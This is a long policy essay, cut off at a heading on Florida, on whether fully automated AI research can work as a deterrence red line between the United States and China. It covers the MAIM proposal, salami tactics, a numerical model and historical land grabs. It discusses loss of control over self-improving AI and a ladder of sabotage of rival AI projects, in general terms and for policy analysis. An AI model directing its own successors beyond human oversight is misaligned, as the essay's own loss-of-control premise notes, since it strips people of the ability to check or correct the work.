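# Salami tactics and the red line on automated AI research

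## The proposed red line on fully automated AI research

Fully automated AI research is research and development in which AI systems design, build and test their own successors without human work or direction. Some strategists want rival states, above all the United States and China, to treat it as a red line, meaning a limit that, if crossed, brings a threatened response. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make the best-known argument for this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They expect states to deter each other's bids for dominance in AI by threatening to disrupt them, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

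### The parts of AI research

The daily work of an AI laboratory falls roughly into four parts. Somebody first has to choose which ideas to try, because there aren't enough chips to test most of them. Researchers and engineers then write the programs that prepare data, train a model and measure what it can do. They run experiments, which means starting a training run on hundreds or thousands of chips, watching it, restarting it when a machine fails and collecting the results. Finally, somebody has to judge the results and decide whether a small gain on a test is a real improvement, a fluke, or a sign that the test questions had leaked into the training data.

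In AI-assisted research, people do the work with help from an AI system, which might complete a function or explain an error. Research is partly automated when AI systems carry out whole tasks while people assign them and check the results. It is fully automated when people no longer assign the tasks or check the results. A laboratory where AI systems write nearly all the code is still far from full automation if people choose the experiments and interpret the results.

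In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the policy research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that by October 2026 AI systems already automated significant parts of AI research. Several leading laboratories report that AI generates most of their new code, but no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Outsiders cannot rule out an undisclosed system that does, because laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI systems direct, or how many improvements began as an AI system's idea. A foreign government would start with even less information.

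Full automation, the far end of the scale, draws interest because it could start a feedback loop. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, estimates that thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. Many copies of an AI system can run in parallel, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. These systems could build better successors, which would enlarge the effective workforce again. In such an "intelligence explosion", years of progress would take months. Diminishing returns to research labour work against the loop, as do tasks that are hard to automate. GovAI thinks the loop could overcome both, but describes the evidence as preliminary.

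Writers often call the loop recursive self-improvement, a broad term. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish it from routine AI development. A deterring state would have to answer the same question from outside, with much more at stake.

### Deterrence in plain terms

To deter someone is to dissuade them from an action by threatening consequences. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit sceptical of MAIM in its current form, explains the terms using the example of Taiwan. The United States is the deterring state, and China is the state it hopes to restrain. The unwanted action is a large-scale attack on the island, and the red line is the start of such an attack. The United States leaves its exact response unclear, a policy called strategic ambiguity, but the threat includes possible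 military intervention and severe economic consequences.

A red line also needs a trigger, which is the observable condition that counts as proof of a crossing. The line and the trigger are nearly the same for an invasion of Taiwan, because an invasion fleet is hard to hide. They differ for AI research, because the red line concerns who directs the work inside a company's computers, while a foreign intelligence service sees buildings, power lines, chip purchases and whatever internal messages it can steal. Two data centres could look identical from orbit even if people ran the research in one and AI systems ran it in the other.

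A threat is credible only if the other side believes that the deterring state can carry it out and is willing to do so despite the harm to itself. Such a threat can work in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the unwanted action likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invasion would stall. Deterrence by punishment threatens to leave the aggressor worse off even if the action succeeds, for example through economic sanctions. Drawing on the political scientist Michael Mazarr, MIRI describes credible denial as steadier and less escalatory, but says that a threat to make failure only somewhat more likely may not deter a determined rival.

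The same essay summarizes this as a checklist of seven conditions. Three concern the red line: the unwanted action must be impossible without crossing it, and the deterring state must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. Two concern capability and will. The last two require that the threatened harm outweigh the possible gain and that the other government weigh consequences, though it need not be perfectly rational.

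### The case for MAIM

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt once ran Google. Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared and is now chief AI officer at Meta. Their argument starts from superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built superintelligence and kept control of it might gain what they call a strategic monopoly. For instance, it might learn to locate every nuclear submarine or stop every incoming missile, so that its rivals' nuclear weapons no longer protected them. If the state lost control, the system would endanger everybody. Either outcome would put other states' survival in question, so when one state is close to building superintelligence, the others have a reason to act before it finishes.

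Much of the argument depends on the second branch, loss of control. A state might trust a friendly power not to abuse a monopoly, but good intentions don't help once the developer has lost control of its system. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, say that even allies of the developing state would have grounds for grave concern.

As precedent, Hendrycks and colleagues cite the United States' serious consideration of crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The episode only partly supports them, because a strong motive for disruption did not lead to a decision to disrupt. American officials weighed a preventive attack but dropped the idea, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

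The authors' other premise is that disruption is feasible. Advanced AI needs enormous data centres, which stand above ground, and no state can currently defend them against hypersonic missiles. Building them deep underground could take three to five times as long and would still leave them open to hackers and disloyal insiders. The authors therefore conclude that MAIM is already the default condition among the leading AI powers and needs no treaty to take effect. In their view, any state that seeks a monopoly should expect a rival to disable its project.

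They arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder:

| Rung | What it involves, in general terms |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Learning what a rival's project is doing |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly degrading the work |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disrupting data centres or their power supply |
| Physical attack | Destroying data centres or the power plants that feed them |
| Broader hostilities | Large-scale attacks, or threats against assets unrelated to AI |

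Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They want both sides to know the rungs in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want large data centres built far from cities, and inspections that would let a deterring state spare facilities that only run consumer services. The first four rungs are threats of denial, since each measure targets the AI project itself, and the top rung adds a threat of punishment.

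MIRI disputes that the lower rungs would deny anything. It expects sabotage to cause delay at most, because developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. The essay acknowledges that this is a small sample, and games are weak evidence of how governments would act. But if sabotage can only cause delay, a MAIM threat strong enough to deter has to rely on punishment, which is more dangerous than denial.

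Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. Threats tied to an especially risky way of developing AI would push that rival towards less risky ways, and protecting the project against sabotage would use up some of its research budget. This is a reasonable defence, but a threat can steer developers from one method to another only if the red line lets both governments tell the two apart.

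### Intelligence recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues call the risky method an intelligence recursion, which they define as "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D". They picture a population of AI systems that collectively design the next generation, whereas older writing tended to imagine a single program rewriting itself.

They give the example of a single AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human pace and runs as 10,000 copies. Together the copies would do the work of a million researchers, but the argument does not depend on so large a number. Even if the recursion sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, which might be enough for a lasting lead, and also for a disaster. They consider loss of control the likely result of recursion at full speed, since present safeguards are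 unreliable and nobody can rehearse the later stages safely.

The paper is less definite about what would trigger the threat. Its chapter on deterrence refers to "destabilizing AI projects", a broader and vaguer category than fully automated AI research, and a table elsewhere lists defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked problems", which are open-ended and have no clean solution. Hendrycks was more specific later, in a social media post quoted by MIRI that gave a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja similarly wrote that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were autonomously engineering the next generation.

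Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with MIRI about how long a recursion would take. Hendrycks expects it to last months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. MIRI answers that it could move too fast for that, and that a state that waits until capable AI researchers are already at work would have almost no margin for error. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years, and add that better inspection would allow earlier red lines if this one proved too late. Both estimates are forecasts, since no recursion has taken place.

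More important for this report, the definition names only AI-assisted research and fully autonomous research. It leaves out the partly automated research in between, which is where the laboratories are today, according to RAND's description.

### Whether any government has adopted the red line

News coverage up to late November 2026 shows no government declaring a red line on automated AI research, although it could have missed a passage in an official Chinese, Russian or British document. The United States and China, which have the most advanced projects, have discussed related matters. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two official announcements, which both promise an exchange of views on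 risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House version says "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI", but this is just President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Neither announcement, as quoted there, names anything that one state would refuse to tolerate in the other.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the two sides also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Bessent said that when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites the Chinese news agency's account, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control. VOA's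 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The agreement concerns the use of AI in war, so a laboratory could hand all its research to AI systems without breaching it.

A wider group of leaders has come closer to the idea of a threshold. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 signatories asked UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A meeting is a mild response, and the call does not specify the thresholds. It is also not binding, and neither the United States nor China signed it (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, addressed automated research directly. According to *We must pressure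 AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, he urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe.

Some members of the US Congress want to go further at home. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). Separate House and Senate bills would ban superintelligence and restrict systems that could help create it. Both were in committee when The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) described them. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Senator Sanders intends to revive the legislation in January. These proposals would penalize companies and their staff under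 domestic law, which is different from threatening to disrupt a foreign project.

Threats of that sort come only from people out of office. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes a paper by Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, on what Washington might do if China were first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human reasoning. His options range from cyberattacks to missiles and bombs, which are the most dangerous option and a last resort. The paper is not government policy, and its threshold is AGI, a term Hendrycks and Khoja reject because they think it means too little to shape a rival's expectations.

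*Superintelligence Strategy* says that MAIM needs no treaty, so governments' silence does not refute it. But the paper also says that each side's readiness to disrupt the other's AI projects must be common knowledge. Governments may have secret plans, but these cannot restrain a rival that doesn't know about them.

Any state that adopted the red line would face a problem that MIRI raised within weeks of the proposal. AI research is automated in increments, and no single increment might seem to justify an attack. It is therefore unclear at which step the deterring state would carry out its threat, and whether the developing state could identify that step beforehand.

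## How small steps can defeat a threat

Deterrence theorists call this difficulty "salami tactics." Thomas Schelling traces it back to childhood in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A boy who has been told not to go into the water dips his feet from the bank and can fairly claim not to be in it. When nobody objects, he stands up, then wades about, then wades a little deeper. Each position differs so little from the one before that an objection would look arbitrary, so his parents never stop him and end up shouting at him not to swim out of sight.

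Schelling, an economist writing about the Cold War, thought that governments' commitments wear away in much the same way. Every commitment has a threshold, and violations below it bring no response. No country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers stray over its border. Governments sometimes leave the threshold vague on purpose. The Eisenhower administration announced that it might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, a Taiwanese-held island off the Chinese coast, depending on whether the attack looked like the prelude to one on Taiwan itself. More often the threshold is vague because nobody can write down every case in advance.

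A rival can test how large a violation the defender will tolerate. It stops a convoy or flies over a border, and if it meets resistance, it calls the incident a mistake. If it meets none, it repeats the act on a larger scale, now with a precedent in its favour. This method works only if there is no sharp break between trivial and serious violations. The rival can then start with a violation too small to provoke a response and escalate gradually, without ever presenting the dramatic challenge that the defender promised to meet.

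*National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014), a set of lecture notes, describes an imagined Soviet campaign of this sort against West Berlin. Military advisers arrive in East Germany, followed by tanks for them to train with. The Soviets stage some border incidents and send a division to keep things calm. They then close the road to West Berlin, as a sovereign ally might after such clashes. Each step has an innocent explanation, and the Americans have to ask each time whether it is an invasion.

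In Slantchev's account, the United States responded by stationing troops in Europe. They were too few to win a land war, but to attack, the Soviets would have had to overwhelm them with a very large force and kill a great many Americans. That would have left no doubt about Soviet intentions and made it very hard for the United States to stand aside. The troops worked as a trip-wire because they forced the Soviets, who might otherwise have advanced in small steps, to take one large, unmistakable step if they wanted to advance at all.

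Without such a barrier, a successful small step also changes the defender's task from deterrence to what Schelling calls compellence, which means making somebody act or undo what they have done. A driver who has parked across a road can wait, because an approaching driver must decide whether to collide. If the approaching driver wants to clear the road by threatening to ram the parked car, he has to start driving at it. Once a rival has taken a slice, the defender is in the approaching driver's position and must begin the confrontation. Slantchev adds that a compellent demand needs a deadline, or the other side can stall.

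Schelling thought salami tactics could fail. The Soviet Union built up its position in Cuba for a long time, apparently unaware that American tolerance had a limit, and the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would not provoke an American response. Uncertainty can also help the defender. If a state is known to react sometimes when it doesn't have to, its rivals will be less tempted by the loopholes. Schelling compared this to an occasional booby trap, placed at random by someone who cannot afford a reliable trip-wire. Defenders of MAIM make a similar argument.

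### When taking a slice pays

Schelling explains how the erosion works but gives no rule for when a state would tolerate it. The political scientist Richard Maass gives one in *Salami Tactics* (2021). He defines salami tactics as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence at an adversary's expense without provoking major retaliation.

The definition has four parts. First, the two sides are enduring rivals, and each counts the other's gain as its own loss. Second, the moves are faits accomplis, deliberate changes that one side makes without the other's consent, so that the other must either accept the new situation or take on the burden of undoing it. Third, each move is limited, meaning the expanding state does not expect it to bring major retaliation. Fourth, more moves may follow, though nobody needs to have planned the whole series. Maass regards Russia's annexation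 of Crimea, for example, as largely opportunistic. He also cites a count by Dan Altman in which states since the First World War have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by coercive threat.

Maass models the decision in two stages. The expanding state first chooses whether to act. If it does, it pays a cost, *c*, and gains some influence, *i*. The defending state then accepts the change or retaliates. Acceptance costs it *i*, plus whatever further losses it expects to follow, *x*. Retaliation costs it *r* and has a probability *v* of reversing the change. It should therefore retaliate when

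*v* × (*i* + *x*) > *r*

The defending state compares what it would lose by retaliating with the present and future losses it could expect to avert. Retaliation includes sanctions and other non-military measures as well as force, whereas many earlier models allowed only acceptance or war. The defending state also has to guess at *x* because it does not know what its rival intends, and it may greatly overestimate or underestimate the rival's aims.

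For the expanding state, the sum depends on what it expects in return. If it expects acceptance, its gains need only exceed *c*. If it expects retaliation, it should still go ahead when

(1 − *v*) × (*i* + *X*) > *c* + *u*

where *X* is the further gain it hopes for and *u* is the harm that retaliation would do to it. A state can thus expect punishment and act anyway, provided that the prize is large and reversal unlikely.

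Five conditions favour salami tactics in this model: retaliation would hurt the defending state, reversal is unlikely, the move itself takes little effort, the defending state has little fear of further moves, and the expanding state expects more gains. An expanding state can improve its chances on each count, for example by threatening to hit back, making the change physically hard to undo, leaving the work to private parties, or giving legal reasons and insisting that its aims are limited. The last two conditions are in some tension, since a state with large ambitions has to keep its rival from noticing them. Maass warns that frequent and brazen moves make this harder.

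### Twenty slices

An illustration with invented numbers helps to show how the defending state's rule behaves. Suppose that a deterring state stands to lose 100 in total, in 20 slices of 5. Retaliation costs it 10 and works half the time. Let *p* be its belief that the slicing will continue to the end once it has accepted the present slice. It should then retaliate if

0.5 × (5 + *p* × remaining loss) > 10

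If the rival had tried to take all 100 at once, retaliation would have been worth 50 to the deterring state, five times its cost. Retaliation over a single slice is worth only 2.5, a quarter of its cost, if no more slices will follow. Whether the state should act therefore depends on how many more slices it expects the rival to take. The fewer slices remain, the more confident it must be that the rival will keep taking them.

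| Slice | Loss still to come afterwards | Belief needed if retaliation works half the time | Belief needed if it works one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 70 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 45 | 0.33 | No belief suffices |
| 16 | 20 | 0.75 | No belief suffices |
| 17 | 15 | No belief suffices | No belief suffices |

At the seventeenth slice, even a deterring state that is certain it will lose everything it has left would gain only 10 from retaliating, which is no more than it would lose by doing so. The rival can therefore take the last 20 units openly.

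The deterring state's actual belief should rise too, since a run of ten slices is evidence that an eleventh is coming, but it may rise too slowly to justify retaliation. A state whose belief climbs evenly from 0.10 at the first slice to 0.30 at the eleventh has not yet had sufficient reason to act. A state that starts at 0.20 should retaliate at once, so in this example a modest difference in initial suspicion decides whether the threat has any force.

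The final column matters because many critics doubt that disruption would work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers it implausible that deterrence would permanently halt AI progress rather than slow it, and MIRI, as the previous section explained, expects sabotage to cause only delay. A delay that is certain to recover a fifth of the value counts the same in this calculation as a one-in-five chance of recovering all of it. In that case, the deterring state must be nearly half convinced to have reason to retaliate at the first slice, and from the eleventh slice on it has no reason to retaliate whatever it believes.

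Assuming equal slices is also probably wrong for AI research. If people still do a tenth of the work at human pace, the research cannot run more than ten times faster, however quickly AI systems finish the rest. Automating half of that last tenth raises the limit to twenty times, and automating all of it removes this limit. The last small steps could therefore increase the speed of research much more than the earlier ones. Similarly, Hendrycks and Khoja think a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage only shortly after it begins research at machine speed. But the supply of chips and the time experiments take also limit the speed of research, so the last step might matter less than this arithmetic suggests.

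Suppose that 60 of the 100 falls in the last slice and the other 40 is split evenly among the first 19, about 2.1 each. Retaliation at the last slice is now worth 30, three times its cost, so the deterring state can justify it without any belief about the future. The state can let the first 19 slices pass and still credibly threaten to retaliate at the twentieth.

The deterring state may even do best to wait. Suppose that at the first slice it puts the chance of the slicing running to the end at 0.25, and that it can retaliate only once. Its expected loss is 26.6 if it never retaliates and 23.3 if it retaliates immediately, including the loss of 10 from retaliating. If it waits until the last slice to retaliate, its expected loss is 21.6, because three times out of four the slicing stops by itself and the state avoids that loss. If it puts the chance of the slicing running to the end above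 about 0.31, it should retaliate at once.

Waiting also requires the deterring state to see the last slice in time. If it cannot, waiting means accepting everything, a loss of 26.6, which is worse than acting at once. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the state has at least about a two-in-three chance of spotting that slice in time. That is a demanding standard for detecting a change inside a company's computers. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

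### The same objection in AI research

David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay, applies the salami argument to how much the best models speed up AI researchers' work. He expects this speed-up to rise smoothly, with no obvious point at which it stops being assistance.

This makes several of the essay's seven conditions harder to meet. A speed-up is hard to monitor, even inside the company, and hard to communicate as a red line because the two governments would measure it differently. The threat also loses credibility, because a government that has tolerated one level of speed-up will struggle to explain to its public or its allies why it is ready to risk a war over the next. One condition is easier to meet, since an intelligence recursion cannot happen without crossing a line drawn at full automation.

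Abecassis considers drawing the line earlier, at the capabilities that would make automated research possible, and sees three problems. AI capabilities advance broadly, so a company trying to build a better programming model will probably also build a better AI researcher. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be, even in a narrow field such as finding software vulnerabilities. And a model can improve considerably after its main training, through further training or software that lets it plan and use tools, so a model that passes inspection might fail it months later. He prefers to apply the threat to a much earlier stage, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power.

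Wildeford and Delaney made the objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* by comparing AI with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is a single event that both sides would recognize. They ask what level of development would be too much for China if the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence. They add that training AI models is currently normal and legitimate, while firing missiles at data centres is far outside accepted behaviour. The attacker might also face severe retaliation. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. All of this makes carrying out the threat more harmful to the country that made it, and in Maass's model that lets a rival take larger slices.

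In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Oscar Delaney writes that the United States might slowly expand its installed computing power and its training runs so that China never sees a clear break that would prompt it to intervene. He describes recursive self-improvement, the supposed red line, as "quite fuzzy and continuous".

Computing power has one advantage as a trigger, which is that a foreign government can see some signs of it from outside, but a company can double its computing power without automating any more of its research. The speed-up that Abecassis discusses is much closer to what a deterring state would fear, but it is much harder for an outsider to see. A developing state could exceed a limit on one while staying well within a limit on the other.

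Neither version shows that the loss itself builds evenly. Delaney says the gap in capabilities between two countries is what matters, and he thinks a small lead could widen rapidly once one side has automated its research. Danger can grow without a visible jump and still come mostly near the end. In that case, a deterring state can sensibly tolerate the early steps, as long as it recognizes the late ones.

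### Whether a threat needs a precise line

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't require a precise line announced in advance. A state can also shape what a rival expects through ambiguity and continuing communication, they say. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also point to law, where courts apply deliberately loose words such as "reasonable" and people still adjust their behaviour.

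Delaney offers a similar counterpoint to his own objection. NATO has no exact rule for when it would shoot down a Russian jet or drone, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that incursions would always go unpunished. Similarly, the United States might hold back from an all-out race even without knowing the exact point at which China would respond.

These examples support a limited conclusion. If an attack blacked out a country, everybody would know that something grave had happened and when, even if nobody had defined the threshold. Research automation may provide no such event. Nobody can be sure why the grid has escaped attack, since a rival could have had other reasons to leave it alone. Delaney's aircraft are a closer match for research automation. In that case, ambiguity seems to limit the size and frequency of the violations without ending them, roughly as Schelling's account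 would predict.

A limit of that kind might be worth having for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold back destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a verifiable deterrence regime. *Against racing to AGI* also finds some value in a temporary effect, because mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas in a race each side tries to slow only the other.

The legal comparison is weakened by the lack of a judge between rival states. Loose legal standards work partly because a judge decides each disputed case and the decision guides the next one. Rival states have to establish which steps are acceptable through their own responses. If the developing state takes a step and its rivals don't respond, it can treat that step as a precedent.

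Hendrycks and Khoja propose filling this gap with detailed, continuing dialogue about how each state would respond to specific developments. Talks could set agreed limits along a continuous range of activity, as parents might tell a child that he may go into the water up to his knees. But naming a forbidden point tends to imply that everything short of it is allowed, which is presumably one reason governments like ambiguity.

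Thresholds are also useful only if states can tell when a rival has crossed them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of disruption to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state must make the threat over a line that it cannot monitor until the threat has secured those inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja can partly answer this objection, since intelligence agencies spy on rival technology anyway and security at most AI laboratories is, in their words, "remarkably lax". A state might therefore learn enough by espionage to begin making demands, but only if the laboratories stay insecure.

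Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talks fail, early escalation can itself show the developing state that it has crossed a line. Delaney makes the same point about China, which he expects would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, leaving time to negotiate before anything worse. In effect, the deterring state also acts in small steps.

Schelling gives a historical example of this kind of pressure. In June 1945, French forces were occupying a part of northern Italy that de Gaulle wanted to annex, and they announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army, which depended entirely on American supplies, would receive no more until it withdrew. This worked without his sending troops, and the French could hardly answer a stopped delivery with force. A deterring state with similar leverage over its rival's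 AI industry could act before a provocation was large enough to justify missiles.

Moving down the escalation ladder to a lower-cost response helps only if the chance of success falls proportionally less than the cost. In the model, retaliation is worthwhile when the loss at stake exceeds the cost of retaliating divided by its chance of success. That threshold is 20 for a response that costs 10 and works half the time, and also for one that costs 2 and works one time in ten. MIRI's doubts about sabotage suggest that effectiveness might fall at least as fast as cost. *Against racing to AGI* adds that better surveillance may make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If AI projects also became resistant to cyberattack, the deterring state would have little left to threaten except missiles.

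The model counts only whether retaliation reverses the present change and prevents later ones. It leaves out an effect that matters to Hendrycks and Khoja, which is that an early cyberattack could persuade the developing state that more will follow. A response can therefore be useful even if it fails to stop the project, but only if the developing state understands the message. Hendrycks and Khoja say elsewhere in their essay that sabotage can deter even when nobody can attribute it, because the risk of disruption makes a project less attractive. That may be true, but a company can't learn from an anonymous failure which of its activities provoked the sabotage, and its engineers may blame a faulty cooling system. A deterring state that wants to mark a line has to reveal, at least privately, that it was responsible and why, which makes the response harder to deny and more dangerous.

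Delaney thinks a threat can still work without a clear line. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that it will disrupt American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 25 percent chance that all three happen. They are one analyst's judgments, but they show that someone can take the salami objection seriously and still think disruption is more likely than not once a state feels sufficiently threatened.

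### When nobody intends to slice

The analogy is still imperfect, because companies automate their research to save their engineers' time and get ahead of other companies, not to evade a foreign government's red line. The political scientist Robert Farley writes in *Slice that Salami!* that salami slicing takes long-range planning and a careful assessment of the opponent's commitment. A company that gives its AI system more of the debugging has made no such assessment.

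The first part of Maass's definition, an enduring rivalry, fits the United States and China well enough. His assumption that one side's gain is the other's loss fits less well. It holds for territory, but an AI system that escapes its developer's control would threaten both states. A deterring state worried about that outcome can appeal to the interests of the state developing the AI. Spain could hardly have made such an appeal when the United States was taking Florida.

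Research automation is a fait accompli in a weaker sense, because no government asks its rival's consent and the result may be hard to undo. A company can put people back in charge of its experiments, but it cannot unlearn what the automated experiments discovered, and copies of the resulting model can survive the loss of a building. A true fait accompli, though, confronts the other side with a change and forces it to choose whether to accept it. A foreign government that never hears that AI systems now pick a laboratory's experiments has not made that choice. Its silence is therefore not evidence about its resolve, although the developing state may misread it as permission.

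The size of the steps differs too. A state using salami tactics on purpose keeps each step below the level it thinks will bring retaliation, and it pulls back when it meets resistance. Companies adopt whatever works as soon as it works. If a discovery let AI systems take over half of the remaining research in a month, companies would not spread the change out to avoid a foreign reaction. Delaney thinks a sudden jump is possible but would be surprising, given how steady progress has been. A jump would give the deterring state the clear event it otherwise lacks, though possibly too late for it to do much. The state developing the AI could also cross a red line by accident, without having tested where it was.

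Competition between companies leads them to take one small step after another without anyone planning the sequence. The evasion of a foreign threat is unintended, but the companies do intend to automate research, several of them to a great extent, and this goal is no secret. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and they quote Sam Altman of OpenAI on what would follow if AI-led research could do a decade's work in a year or a month.

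In a territorial dispute, the expanding state tries to make its aims seem modest, and its rival tries to work out what they really are. With research automation, the innocent explanation for each step is usually true, but it gives no reason to expect the steps to stop. A deterring state therefore learns little by asking whether its rival is hostile. It can learn more from the trend and from the companies' stated plans, which might justify a fairly high value of *p* from the start. In the 20-slice example, a high *p* favours acting early if the slices are equal, and watching carefully if most of the loss comes at the end.

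Research on preventive war suggests that a state can be attacked even if it gains power gradually. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2017) analyses a model in which power moves from one state to another over many periods, and shows that slow but persistent shifts can cause a war, sometimes only after a delay. The declining state can have reason to fight without any provocation, because it expects to keep losing power. However, both states in the model have complete information, so the declining state knows how power will shift. A government watching a foreign AI company lacks that knowledge and might overestimate or underestimate the trend.

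Commercial motives also change the developing side's calculation. In Maass's model, a fait accompli has a cost, *c*, to the expanding state, and he expects more salami tactics when *c* is low. Automating research can pay for itself, so *c* may be negative, in which case the step is worth taking even if it brings no advantage over a rival state. Deterrence then has to outweigh the commercial value of automation as well as any strategic gain. Reassurance is also less effective than usual, because a government that has given up any ambition to dominate its rival would still have companies that want to automate.

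MAIM is not aimed at those companies. Delaney models the United States as a single decision-maker but acknowledges that independent private companies make many of the key decisions about AI. He expects the US government to become more involved if China begins disrupting American projects. MIRI thinks a government may instead let its companies continue because it fears that any interference would ruin its chance of winning. A foreign threat has to overcome this reluctance before it can change what a laboratory does.

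A state that is developing AI but has not been trying to evade the threat might accept a clear line more readily than one that is deliberately using salami tactics, since it has no campaign to protect. But it would have to impose that line on work its companies already do. While the red line sits at full automation, which no laboratory is known to have reached, the threat is what Schelling called deterrence, because the deterring state only has to persuade its rival not to take a step. Moving the line back to a level of automation that the companies have already passed would make it compellence, because the deterring state would be demanding that they give something up and would have to act first if they refused.

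## Salami tactics and gray-zone campaigns in history

Most of the evidence on how often small steps work comes from disputes over land. In *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017), the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 "land grabs", or seizures of territory by fait accompli, between 1918 and 2016. Over the same period, only 13 publicly declared threats persuaded a state to give up territory.

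Altman explains the distinction with a robber who wants a wallet, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). The robber can kill the owner and take the wallet, which is brute force, or demand it at gunpoint, which is coercion. He can also snatch it and count on the owner to let the matter drop, which is a fait accompli.

The overall ratio of about nine to one hides a change over time. Subtracting Altman's figures for 1945 onward from his totals gives the first row here:

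| Period | Land grabs | Territory given up under public threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1918–1944 | 30 | 11 |
| 1945–2016 | 82 | 2 |
| Whole period | 112 | 13 |

Threats have almost disappeared as a way of gaining land, while small seizures have continued. In 28 of the 112 seizures, the victim was trying to take back what it had just lost. Excluding these leaves 84 separate episodes, or about six and a half for every gain made by threat. Altman leaves out conquest by brute force, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and counts only threats made in public. He also compares gains rather than attempts, so the figures don't show which method is more likely to succeed.

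A third of the episodes met immediate resistance, in the form of 28 attempts to retake land. Even so, Altman writes that most land grabs do not start wars, and that long, intense wars are rarer still. His newer book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024. It attributes many of the wars since 1945 to miscalculated faits accomplis, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). The two findings are compatible because any one grab is fairly unlikely to start a war, but there have been enough grabs to cause many wars.

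A land grab is a single slice, but it can be large. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine lost about 10,000 square miles, two million people and nearly all of its navy, but suffered only one casualty, according to the U.S. Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*.

In his doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), Altman found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 took place in geographical gray areas where ownership was unclear, either on islands between two countries or along ill-defined borders. These grabs were less likely to provoke a war, so states attempted them more often.

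### Florida, 1810–1819

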